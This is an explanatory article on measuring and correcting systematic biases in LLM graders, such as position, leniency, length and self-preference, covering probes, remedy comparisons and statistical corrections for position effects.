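# Correcting known systematic biases in AI evaluations and graders

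## Graders, systematic bias and the ways of dealing with it

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and turns its answers into a score. The system is called the tested model, and whatever judges each answer is the grader. A short program can grade multiple-choice tests, or code that comes with its own checks. Essays, summaries and advice have no single correct form, so evaluators long relied on people to grade them. Many evaluators now use a large language model (LLM) instead, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge" or autograding. They do so mainly because of cost. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an LLM grader costs orders of magnitude less than a human annotator.

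The drawback of this saving is that the score now depends on two models. El Filali and Bedar (2026) observe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that an evaluation of this kind inherits the biases and failure modes of the grading model. Some of these biases are familiar enough that an evaluator can expect them in advance, but it is harder to say what the evaluator should then do with the score.

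### How a grader turns answers into a score

In the simplest format, the grader passes or fails each answer by comparing it with an answer key or a set of instructions, and the evaluator reports the share that passed. The target quantity, meaning what the evaluation is supposed to estimate, is the share of answers that are truly correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, stresses that these are separate numbers. The pass rate estimates how often the grader marks answers correct, and in general it matches the true share only if the grader makes no mistakes.

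On a rating scale, the grader picks one of several levels, usually with the help of a rubric, a document that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each level. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a ten-point rubric for a question about which parts of their aircraft wartime statisticians chose to reinforce. An answer that only names the areas with the fewest bullet holes might earn 3 points. An answer that also explains that aircraft hit in those places often did not return, so nobody could count their holes, might earn 9 or 10. The target quantity here is either the average rating that a trusted expert would have given or the underlying quality that the ten levels divide into steps. The two can differ because the step from 3 to 4 need not cover the same amount of quality as the step from 8 to 9.

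In the remaining format, the grader sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. The evaluator reports a win rate, which is the share of comparisons that model A won against model B. The win rate should estimate the share in which people would have preferred A's answer. It is purely relative, so model A can win 70% of its comparisons even if both models answer badly.

Fiedler notes that evaluators often build a pipeline to grade one model's answers as right or wrong, then reuse it to compare two models. The quantity to estimate is then the difference between the two models' true accuracies. This matters for bias because an error that affects both models equally distorts the difference much less than an error that affects only one.

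All of these target quantities reflect only the judgement of a trusted grader. Removing a grader's bias does not show whether a change that raises the score also helps the people who use the system. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) treats that question separately from the accuracy of the grader.

### Random error and systematic bias

Suppose a tested model answers 40 of 80 questions correctly. The grader passes 36 of the 40 correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 48, so the evaluator reports 60% accuracy when the true figure is 50%. The usual 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in which questions were included in the test, runs from about 49% to 71% and barely includes the true figure.

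Now suppose the evaluator grades ten times as many answers, 800 in all, to get a more precise result. If the grader errs at the same rates, the expected pass rate is still 60%, but the interval narrows to about 57–63%. The true value of 50% is well outside it. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the grader's bias.

The part of the error that shrank is random error, which by chance raises the score in some samples and lowers it in others, so it averages out as the sample grows. The remaining ten points are systematic bias, which pushes scores in a predictable direction and does not shrink as the grader grades more answers.

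The grader's sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that it passes, which in this example is 36 of 40, or 90%. Its specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it fails, here 28 of 40, or 70%. An evaluator needs both figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with the extreme case of a grader that passes every answer. That grader has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, and every model it tests scores 100%.

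A grader's systematic bias can change direction with the accuracy of the model being graded. If the grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity grades a stronger model, one that is right 90% of the time, the expected pass rate is 84%, which is too low. The model gives few wrong answers, so the grader rejects more correct answers than it passes wrong ones. Lee and colleagues work through a grader with these error rates and find that it overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any accuracy above that. An evaluator who knows only that the grader "tends to be generous" could therefore adjust a score in the wrong direction.

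Even a fairly accurate grader can reverse the result of a comparison. Schultzberg considers a product team that uses an LLM grader to check whether a new version of its system beats the old one. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, but its sensitivity is three percentage points lower on the new version's answers. This difference turns a real improvement of 2.0 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points, and a larger test would only make the team more confident in the loss.

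Some common safeguards, such as confidence intervals, address random error but not bias. Confidence intervals are still worth reporting, and few papers do so. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. But an interval around a raw pass rate estimates how often the grader would pass the model's answers, which can differ from how often those answers are correct.

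High agreement between the grader and human raters can also be misleading. Arawjo finds that significance tests on raw LLM scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". Right-or-wrong grading illustrates part of the problem. A simple agreement rate ignores the direction of disagreements, so a grader can match human verdicts on 95% of answers and still shift a score by five points, more than the gap that decides many published comparisons, if every disagreement goes the same way.

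Adding graders helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, because voting does not remove errors they share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine LLM graders from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best single member on any dataset tested.

### What the data can reveal about a grader

To estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator needs a calibration set of answers that have both the grader's verdict and a trusted label, usually from human experts. A correction can only move the score towards the standard set by those labels. Lee and colleagues, for instance, take human judgement as the truth and assume that people agree, or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. This assumption matters when experts disagree about what counts as a good answer.

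Calibration sets are also small, because they require the human labels that the evaluator was trying to save on. If a grader marks 28 of 40 wrong answers as wrong, its observed specificity is 70%, but its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. Lee and colleagues point out that machine grading is cheap enough to make the main test set enormous, which leaves the calibration set as the only source of sampling uncertainty.

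An error rate measures how often a grader is wrong but doesn't explain why. To study the causes, an evaluator can record covariates (measurable features such as an answer's length, its formatting or the family of the model that wrote it) and include them in a statistical model of the grader's verdicts. Dubois and colleagues include the grader's identity, the tested model and the answer's length, and estimate both the quality of the tested models and the tendencies of the graders in one analysis.

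A covariate is hard to adjust for when it correlates with quality. Long answers may score higher because the grader is biased toward length, because they are more complete, or both. Length is then a confounder, since it affects the grader's score and also correlates with true quality, which makes the two effects hard to separate. An adjustment that removes everything associated with length will remove some of the quality signal as well as the bias.

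A grader's bias can be separated from the real quality of the answers only if the bias is identifiable, meaning that enough data could determine it. A preference for whichever answer comes first is identifiable when the evaluator varies the order, since the same pair can then appear in both orders. A preference for length is different because each answer ordinarily has one fixed length, and Xu and colleagues prove that pairwise verdicts alone then cannot divide an answer's apparent quality into real quality and bias. In such a case, an assumption determines any split the software reports. More data of the same kind will not help, so the problem resembles systematic bias rather than random error.

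### Four biases that recur

Position bias is a grader's preference for an answer or option because of its place in the prompt. Leniency is a tendency to pass more answers or give higher scores than the reference standard or other graders do, and severity is the opposite. Length or style bias raises the marks of answers that are longer, more elaborate or better formatted, whatever their content. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own answers or those of models from its own family.

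These biases can occur in more than one grading format. Position bias, for example, can affect a grader that sees only a single answer, because a rubric is itself a list of options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats rating as a multiple-choice task and finds statistically significant position bias across six graders and four datasets, with a pattern that depends on the grader.

More capable graders tend to show these biases less, but they are not free of them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often graders changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. The small Qwen3-1.7B did so in 32% of cases, and the much more capable MiniMax-M2.7 in 14.7%. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen LLM graders and found a strong preference for elaborate answers in cheap models but none in the most advanced ones. Bias also depends on the model family,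 so evaluators still have to measure the particular grader they use. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that length bias varies between families, and warns that a remedy tuned to one provider's models may not work on another's.

### What an evaluator can do about a known bias

**Prevention** happens before grading. An evaluator can show every pair of answers in both orders, choose a grader from outside the families of the tested models, or replace the LLM with a program wherever answers can be checked mechanically. Prevention often works without an estimate of the bias, provided that the evaluator controls its cause. The order of answers is easy to control, but leniency is harder. Stricter instructions may reduce leniency, but the evaluator has to measure the grader again to learn by how much.

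**Correction** changes the reported estimate and its uncertainty to remove a bias that the evaluator has measured or modelled. In the example of the 80 answers, an evaluator who knows that the grader passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones can work back from 48 passes to 40 correct answers, and report 50%. For other kinds of scores, the evaluator might estimate how severe each grader is and subtract the difference, or hold length constant in a regression. Prediction-powered inference, a more general method, starts with an estimate from many machine labels and adjusts it by their error on a few items that also have trusted labels. With all of these methods, the final interval should include the uncertainty of the correction, which often makes it wider than the raw interval.

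**Bounding** helps when the evaluator knows roughly how large a bias could be, but not its exact size. If the grader's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is between 60% and 80%, a pass rate of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy of 40% to 57%, before allowing for random error. That range may be enough to decide that a model falls short of a 70% requirement, but it may be too wide for other decisions. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) develops a formal guarantee of this kind and states that it can mislead if the evaluator overlooks a source of bias larger than any of those measured.

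**Disclosure** states that a bias exists and leaves the score as it is. The statement can be vague ("LLM graders may be lenient") or specific ("the grader passed 12 of 40 wrong answers"). The specific version is much more useful because readers can use its numbers in their own calculations. Dubois and colleagues describe a researcher who discovers that her grader gives lower marks than she does. She could rewrite its instructions, or she could keep the scores and bear in mind that they are conservative. Keeping the scores counts as disclosure if she also tells her readers about the bias.

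Evaluators can combine these responses, for example by balancing the order of answers, correcting for leniency and disclosing a suspected bias towards longer answers that they could not measure. Official guidance encourages evaluators to measure bias but leaves the choice of response largely open. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check the grader for bias, validate its verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample, and consider techniques such as prediction-powered inference. It does not cover how to interpret results.

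Correcting a known bias can be worse than just disclosing it if the correction relies on error rates measured on another model. Suppose that the evaluator whose grader passed 48 of 80 answers had no calibration set for this model and used one from another model's answers, on which the grader had passed half of the wrong answers instead of 30%. Working back from 48 passes would then give 20 correct answers out of 80 (18 of them passing, together with 30 of the 60 wrong ones). The evaluator would report 25%, which is further from the true 50% than the raw score of 60%. Fiedler finds the same thing in simulations that compare two models. When the grader is weak and its accuracy differs enough between the models, a correction that uses one model's error rates for both ends up further from the truth than the raw scores.

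Correcting a bias removes one error but risks introducing another, so evaluators need to weigh the two. What must they know about a bias for correcting it to be better than disclosing it?

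## Listing the biases and measuring each one

To decide whether a bias is worth correcting, an evaluator needs a name for it, a test that measures it and some idea of which way it moves the score. Published studies supply the names and the tests. The same dozen or so biases recur across papers, and most of the tests are easy to copy. Published findings about direction are less reliable because several biases move scores in opposite directions in different graders, so a published list cannot replace measurements on the grader being used.

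### What belongs on the list

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts twelve biases into four groups. Seven concern the surface of an answer: its length, citations, formatting, confident wording, flattery of the user, emotional tone and show of specific detail. Two concern the surrounding text, such as a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. Position is its own group, and the last two biases concern the gender or race that an answer's author claims.

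In this taxonomy, a grader is biased if a change irrelevant to the task systematically shifts its verdict while the quality of the answers stays the same. Accepting 7 as the square root of 36 is a mistake of knowledge or reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues object to earlier lists that called such mistakes biases. Their own list of twelve biases omits leniency. But leniency belongs on an evaluator's list, because passing wrong answers inflates the score whether the cause is a misleading cue or a gap in the grader's knowledge.

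The newest evidence on the direction of these biases comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026). It reran nine of the twelve tests in CALM, an earlier benchmark of grader biases, on two LLM graders from 2024 and five from 2026. It also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing out a verdict. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) is a separate benchmark with nine tests for graders that mark answers about pictures. The table combines these studies with *Judging the Judges*, which measured biases and compared remedies.

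| Bias | Probe | Measure | Same direction in every grader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The same answer in both slots, or one pair in both orders | Signed score for the first slot; share of verdicts that change with the order | No. The pattern depends on the grader, and the effect is small in 2026 LLM graders |
| Leniency | Known-wrong answers, with known-right ones as a control | Share of wrong answers that pass | No. Graders differ widely in how much they let through |
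| Length | The same content at two lengths | Signed score for the longer answer | No. Some graders favour length, and 2026 graders mark padding down |
| Formatting | The same content in formatted and plain text | Signed score for the formatted answer | Mostly. Five graders favoured formatting overall, by very different amounts |
| Self-preference | Matched answers from the grader's own family and another | Signed score for the own-family answer | No. Results vary by grader |
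| Citations | An invented citation on either answer | Verdicts that change, beyond chance | No. Some older graders favour the cited answer, and 2026 graders can turn against it |
| Emotional tone | One answer rewritten as cheerful, sad, angry or fearful | Verdicts that change, beyond chance | Unclear. The effect persists in 2026 graders, but the test pools several tones |
| Claimed majority | A sentence saying that most people prefer the worse answer | Verdicts that change, beyond chance | Yes, towards the majority, where it occurs at all. No 2026 LLM grader tested showed a clear effect |
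| Claimed identity | A note about the author, with a neutral note as a control | Verdicts that change, beyond those that the neutral note changes | Unclear. A neutral note can have as much effect |

Researchers keep adding biases to the list. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) is about how earlier scores influence a new one. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) is about labels that attribute an answer to the grader itself or to another model.

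Biases can also shrink or reverse in newer graders. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the graders from 2024 changed 37% and 21% of their verdicts beyond what chance would explain, while the 2026 LLM graders changed at most 6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five 2026 graders penalised them. An evaluator who relied on the older result and deducted points for length would increase the newer graders' error.

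### Building a probe

A probe is a set of test answers that differ in only one feature, so the evaluator can predict how an unbiased grader would judge them.

To measure position bias, the evaluator puts the same answer in both slots. The correct verdict is a tie, so any preference for one slot comes from position. This test isolates position bias but is easy to pass, because a grader may notice that the texts match. Showing pairs of different answers in both orders is a harder test.

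To measure length bias, the evaluator takes a short answer and expands it without adding facts. In *Judging the Judges*, the originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. The longer answer was in slot A in 34 of the 50 pairs, so counting verdicts by slot would have mixed the effect of length with that of position. The study instead recorded whether each verdict favored the longer answer.

The study measured formatting bias the same way, by comparing an answer in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type, with a plain prose version that had the same content. It at first always put the markdown version in slot A, then added copies with the order swapped so that averaging over both orders would remove any effect of position.

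Self-preference is harder to isolate, because nothing guarantees that answers from two model families are equally good. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple differences can mix bias with real quality, and studies that separated the two by using tasks with checkable answers. If a grader prefers its own family's answer when that answer is verifiably wrong, quality cannot explain the preference. A weaker check is to use graders from other families. If they choose the same answer, it may simply be better.

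To measure leniency, the evaluator gives the grader known-wrong answers to estimate its specificity and known-right answers to estimate its sensitivity. The mistakes in the wrong answers need to be about as subtle as those the tested model makes.

The results of Lee, Park and Im illustrate the last point. They took answers about images, removed or replaced the evidence for them, and measured how far the grader lowered its score as a fraction of the largest possible drop. On a scale of 1 to 10, a fall from 9 to 7 is two points out of a possible eight, or 0.25. When they substituted an unrelated question, the drop was above 0.9 for nearly every grader. When they substituted a black image, it was 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.19 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for GPT-4.1 mini. A black image removes the visual evidence that an answer is right without making the answer wrong. Testing only with unrelated questions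 would have missed these differences between graders.

The measured effect of a cue such as a citation depends on which answer carries it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds invented citations to wrong answers and randomises their position, which detects a bias towards citations but not a bias against them. Lukassen and colleagues therefore test the cue on each answer separately. For the median typed decision model, a fake citation on the worse answer raised accuracy from 66% to 81%, while one on the better answer lowered it to 41%. An evaluator who had tested fake citations only on the worse answer might have concluded that they improve grading.

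### The signed bias score and its controls

*Judging the Judges* summarises each probe in a signed bias score:

b = P(grader prefers the target) − P(grader prefers the other answer)

The target is the answer that the suspected bias would favour, such as the longer one. The bias score, b, is the share of all pairs, including ties, in which the grader prefers the target, minus the share in which it prefers the other answer. It runs from −1 to +1. Suppose a grader prefers the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs and the shorter in 10, with 10 ties. Then b = 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40. The standard error is the square root of (0.60 + 0.20 − 0.40²)/50, or about 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from roughly +0.18 to +0.62. Fifty pairs can reveal a strong bias but give only a rough estimate of its size.

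Opposite preferences can also average out to near zero. GPT-4o's formatting score in the study was +0.10 overall, but +0.35 for mathematics and −0.45 for creative writing.

The score measures bias only if the two answers are equally good, and control pairs test this assumption. For length, the study cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, so that the longer version was more complete. All five graders chose the complete version in 88–100% of cases. A grader that does this but is neutral on filler is responding to completeness, so only a grader that also prefers filler has a length bias.

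As a human control for formatting bias, two annotators compared 30 pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four graders 73–97%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample was tiny and one annotator was the study's author, but a preference of 97% is hard to explain by readability alone.

Another control is to run the same prompt twice, because some graders change their verdict even when nothing in the prompt has changed. Lukassen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 did this on about 9% of one set of prompts. They subtracted this rate from the share of verdicts that changed when they added the cue, and called the remainder the excess. They also compared notes about an author's identity with a neutral note, "software engineer". The neutral note changed the typed decision models' verdicts about as often as the identity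 notes did. Zhou and colleagues compared the same answers with and without an identity statement, so their figures for gender and race may partly measure the effect of adding any odd opening sentence.

Trusted labels add a further control. CALM rates a grader by how often its verdict stays the same after a cue is added, whether or not the verdict was right. Zhou and colleagues object that this measure of self-consistency cannot distinguish a biased verdict from a wrong one. A grader counts as robust if it picks the wrong answer through lack of knowledge and keeps it after the cue, but as biased if the cue happens to move it to the right answer.

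An alternative measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of pairs a grader judged correctly without the cue that it gets wrong once the cue is present. Across 18 graders, the overall rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to grade. Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted this rate poorly. Two reward models, which output only a quality score, were both about 83% accurate without cues, but their sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

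This measure has its own weakness, because it also counts random changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of only about two percentage points over 4,504 verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a net loss of more than 21 points. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average score, so the net figure is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know how far the cues moved the result.

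### What the 2026 comparison of remedies found

*Judging the Judges*, by an independent researcher, tested five graders between April and June 2025, so all are now old. It compared a plain prompt with eight remedies and focused on four: asking in both orders and calling a tie if the verdicts differ; scoring five criteria with a rubric; reasoning step by step before the verdict; and combining all three. It used 375 probe pairs of its own; 400 human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark; and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

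The table gives the bias scores under the plain prompt, followed by the percentage agreement with the benchmark labels on MT-Bench and then LLMBar.

| Grader | Formatting | Length | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |
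| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |

Formatting was the largest bias for every grader except Llama, whose preference for longer answers was slightly stronger. Position scores stayed within 0.04 of zero. The paper describes self-preference as varied but gives the figures for each grader only in its released data. Claude appeared to prefer shorter answers, but it chose them in only six more of the 50 pairs than it chose longer ones, which is too few to rule out chance unless almost all the other verdicts were ties.

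The combined remedy raised agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini Flash and 4.5 for Llama. The gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remain statistically significant under both of the study's tests after correcting for its 20 comparisons. Claude's gain from reasoning alone remains significant under only one. No remedy made a clear difference for Gemini Pro or GPT-4o, but the sample was too small to reliably detect gains below four or five points.

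On LLMBar, by contrast, asking in both orders lowered agreement for all five graders, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, and the combined remedy lowered Llama's by 13 points. Reasoning raised Claude's agreement by 13 points and didn't lower any grader's.

Ties explain much of the contrast. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but under the plain prompt every grader except Claude called only 3–4% ties. Asking in both orders raised those graders' rates to 13–21%, so part of the improvement on MT-Bench may have come from moving closer to the human tie rate. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so each extra tie is an error. Tie rates cannot explain Claude's gains, because Claude already called 24% of pairs ties and the combined remedy halved that figure.

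The remedies that raised agreement did not consistently reduce the biases. Reasoning lowered the formatting score from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. Under the combined remedy, however, Claude's score rose to +0.73, and the preference for longer answers increased in four of the five graders, including the three whose agreement improved most. Many of these changes are within the noise for 50 pairs, but they provide no evidence that the combined remedy worked by removing bias. An evaluator who changes a grader's prompt has to rerun every probe, including those for biases the change did not target.

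### Where probes mislead

Artificial pairs can exaggerate a bias, because most probes use answers of equal quality and cues have the most effect on close calls. Lukassen and colleagues found that, in all but two of their tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A formatting score of +0.76 on equal answers therefore does not show how much formatting adds to a win rate when one answer is plainly better, and an evaluator cannot simply subtract a bias score from a benchmark result.

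A probe can also miss a bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no position bias on identical answers. But when *Judging the Judges* had it judge each MT-Bench pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, its tie rate rose from 3% to 14%, which means its verdict changed between the two orders on a noticeable share of real pairs.

Rewriting an answer may change more than the evaluator intended. Giving the better answer an emotional tone cut the median typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42% in the October 2026 tests, but the model that rewrote the answers may also have made them less clear. Some rewrites reversed almost every LLM grader's verdict, while others reversed almost none. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgements of the same pairs could settle whether the tone was the cause.

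### Biases that nobody has listed

Nobody can write a test for a bias they haven't identified, but the bias can still show up in a grader's mistakes. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such biases. A strong model first rewrites wrong answers to exploit a known bias. The grader chooses between these and the right answers and explains its choices. The strong model then reads the explanations of the mistakes and proposes further biases. *BiasScope* tests each proposed bias by rewriting the wrong answers in a second labelled set to exploit it, and accepts the bias if the grader's error rate rises.

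The search found between 14 and 48 accepted biases in each of seven small open models, including a preference for novel information. The number grew with the amount of data. For one grader, a single round of the search found 12 biases in a quarter of a data set and 27 in the full set, so a complete list is unlikely.

The count may be too high, because a proposed bias is accepted if it increases errors at all, so one with no real effect has roughly an even chance of passing. Many entries may also share one cause, the length of the answers. In a check with a Llama grader, the rewrites raised the error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it fell to 27.9% after Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to their original length. They take the remaining three-point increase as evidence that length was not the key factor. However, length appears to account for most of the rise, although cutting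 an answer short can also make it less convincing.

An evaluator with a calibration set can run a simpler residual check. A residual is the difference between the grader's verdict and the trusted label. Suppose the grader passes 240 of 400 answers and human experts accept 200, an average residual of ten percentage points. The evaluator then groups the answers by features that no listed bias covers. Among the 100 answers that end with a summary, the grader passes 75 and the experts accept 45, an average residual of 30 points. Among the other 300, the grader passes 165 and the experts accept 155, an average residual of about three points.

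Summaries may be causing the bias, but answers with summaries may also differ in other ways. The evaluator can test this by adding summaries to some answers and removing them from others. The evaluator should also confirm the pattern on a fresh set of labelled answers, because testing 20 unrelated features at the usual 5% threshold will produce about one false positive on average.

Residual checks can reveal a pattern only in features that the evaluator records, and they miss any bias that the human experts share with the grader. If both overrate confident wording, for example, the residuals will not show it. The overall gap of ten points can be measured without finding a cause, because it already includes the combined effect of every bias, listed or not, that separates the grader from the experts on these answers.

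## Removing position effects

Position bias is the easiest of the four recurring biases to remove, because the evaluator chooses which answer comes first. The evaluator can vary the order so that the effect cancels out, or estimate the effect from the grader's verdicts and subtract it. Estimating the effect can take fewer grader calls, but it relies on an assumption about how position changes a verdict.

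### Both orders: averaging or calling a tie

Suppose a grader compares answers from models A and B to the same questions, with each pair shown in both orders. A wins 70% of the verdicts when its answer comes first and 40% when it comes second. Only the order changes, so apart from chance, the 30-point gap comes from position.

An evaluator who shows each pair in both orders needs a rule for combining the two verdicts. Averaging counts each verdict as half a comparison. Under the tie rule, there is a winner only if both verdicts agree. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, use the tie rule to grade student essays. A pair scores 1 if the first essay wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and 0.5 otherwise.

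The two rules often give the same win rate. Suppose A wins 40 of 100 pairs in both orders, B wins 30 in both orders, and the answer shown first wins the other 30. Both rules give A half a win for each of those 30 pairs, so A's win rate is 55%. The rules differ if the grader can declare a tie. When A wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives A 0.75 of a win and the tie rule gives 0.5. The results also differ if the evaluator drops ties from the count, since A then wins 40 of the remaining 70 pairs in the example above, or 57%.

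The tie rule also discards the strength of each preference. Suppose the grader gives A a 95% chance of being better in one order and a 45% chance in the other. The verdicts conflict, so the result is a tie, although the average probability is 70% in A's favour. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the loss with Llama-3.1-8B, a small grader from 2024. On a benchmark of labelled pairs, with a tie counting as half right, its score rose from 56.7% when they combined its finished verdicts to 73.1% when they combined its probabilities first and then took the more likely verdict.

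However, naming a firm winner on such uncertain pairs raised the squared error, which penalises confident mistakes, from 0.240 to 0.265. Reporting the average probability instead kept the higher accuracy and lowered the error to 0.222. With GPT-4o, a stronger grader, using probabilities improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point. An evaluator can use the probabilities only if the grader's provider reveals them.

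The tie rule loses the most information when the grader is inconsistent. Mistral-7B, one of five graders Shibata and Miyamura tested, gave inconsistent verdicts on 51.4% of swapped pairs. It was also the only grader with which their method did worse than an existing direct-scoring method on essays by English learners. But if two answers are about equally good, a tie is the right verdict, and a conflict between the orders is a useful sign that a person should look at the pair.

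### One order or two

Showing every pair twice doubles the number of calls. The alternative is to show each pair once, with A first on a randomly chosen half of the questions. Position then favours A as often as B, so the expected win rate is still 55%. The table compares the designs for the example above, using the split of 40, 30 and 30.

| Design | Calls to the grader | Standard error of the win rate |
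|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one order each | 200 | 3.4 points |
| 200 questions, both orders | 400 | 2.9 points |
| 400 questions, one order each | 400 | 2.4 points |

A second verdict on the same question partly repeats the first, so the same 400 calls give a more precise result if the evaluator uses them for new questions. Showing the grader both orders makes more sense when questions are scarce, or when answers from the tested models cost more than grader calls.

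The single-order design removes the bias from the average but not from individual verdicts, so an evaluator who needs to know which answer to a particular question is better has to ask in both orders. The design also requires each order to be used equally often. If A came first in 80% of trials, its raw win rate would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, nine points above the balanced figure. Tossing a coin for each question is safer, but with 200 questions the share with A first is typically three or four percentage points away from half, which moves the win rate by about one point. Assigning exactly half the questions to each order avoids this error and requires no extra grading.

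### The position term

The statistical route describes position bias with a number that the evaluator can estimate. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so that 0 means an even chance:

log-odds that the first-shown answer wins = quality difference + position term

The quality difference is the first-shown answer's quality minus the other's. It changes sign when the answers swap places, while the position term stays the same. In the example, A wins 70% of the time when it comes first, and B wins 60% of the time when B comes first, which gives two equations:

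- A first: ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 = quality difference + position term
- B first: ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 = −quality difference + position term

Half the sum is the position term, 0.63, and half the difference is A's quality advantage, 0.22. Without the position term, A would win 1/(1 + e^(−0.22)) of the comparisons, or about 55%.

The position term is identifiable because the order varies while the answers stay the same. The two orders give two equations for two unknowns, the difference in quality and the position effect. If answer A always came first, there would be only one equation, and a 70% win rate could mean that A is much better, that the grader favours the first slot, or a mixture of both.

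The same calculation works when the orders are unbalanced, as long as both occur. Suppose the evaluator has 500 verdicts, with A first in 400 of them. The raw win rate is 64%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 68%. The model treats the two orders separately and still gives a corrected rate of about 55%, which is outside that interval. The corrected rate has an interval of 50% to 61%, which would narrow slightly to 51% to 60% with 250 verdicts in each order.

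### How one term saves the second call

If the grader's position term is the same for every pair, the evaluator can estimate it once, by showing some pairs in both orders, and subtract it from results that the grader gave in one order only. If a new model C always came first and won 70% of its comparisons, the correction would lower its log-odds from 0.85 to 0.22, and its corrected win rate would again be about 55%.

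*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of this method that doesn't require grading any pair in both orders. If the evaluator picks pairs and their order at random, the first answer is no better than the second on average, so a grader without position bias would give the first answer an average probability of about 50% of being better. Mistral-7B gave it 51%, but Llama2-7B gave it 78%, and the excess over 50% measures the bias.

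Adding a term for this excess greatly improved Llama2-7B's agreement with human scores but made little difference to Mistral-7B's. For the same number of calls, judging in one order with the term performed about as well as judging in both orders, and often better when there were few calls. These graders are small and old, and the method works less well if the grader returns a verdict without a probability.

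*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives every tested model a quality score and every grader its own position term, and shows exactly which sets of comparisons can determine that term. Showing one pair in both orders is enough if the comparisons connect all the models, but the term can be determined even if no pair appears twice.

Suppose a grader sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, and the first-shown model wins 65% of the time in each case. Quality alone cannot explain this, because X would have to be better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X. Adding the three log-odds cancels the quality differences and leaves three times the position term, so the position term is 0.62. This calculation assumes that one quality score per model explains all its comparisons. If the grader actually prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, the calculation will wrongly attribute that pattern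 to position bias. Showing a single pair in both orders avoids this problem.

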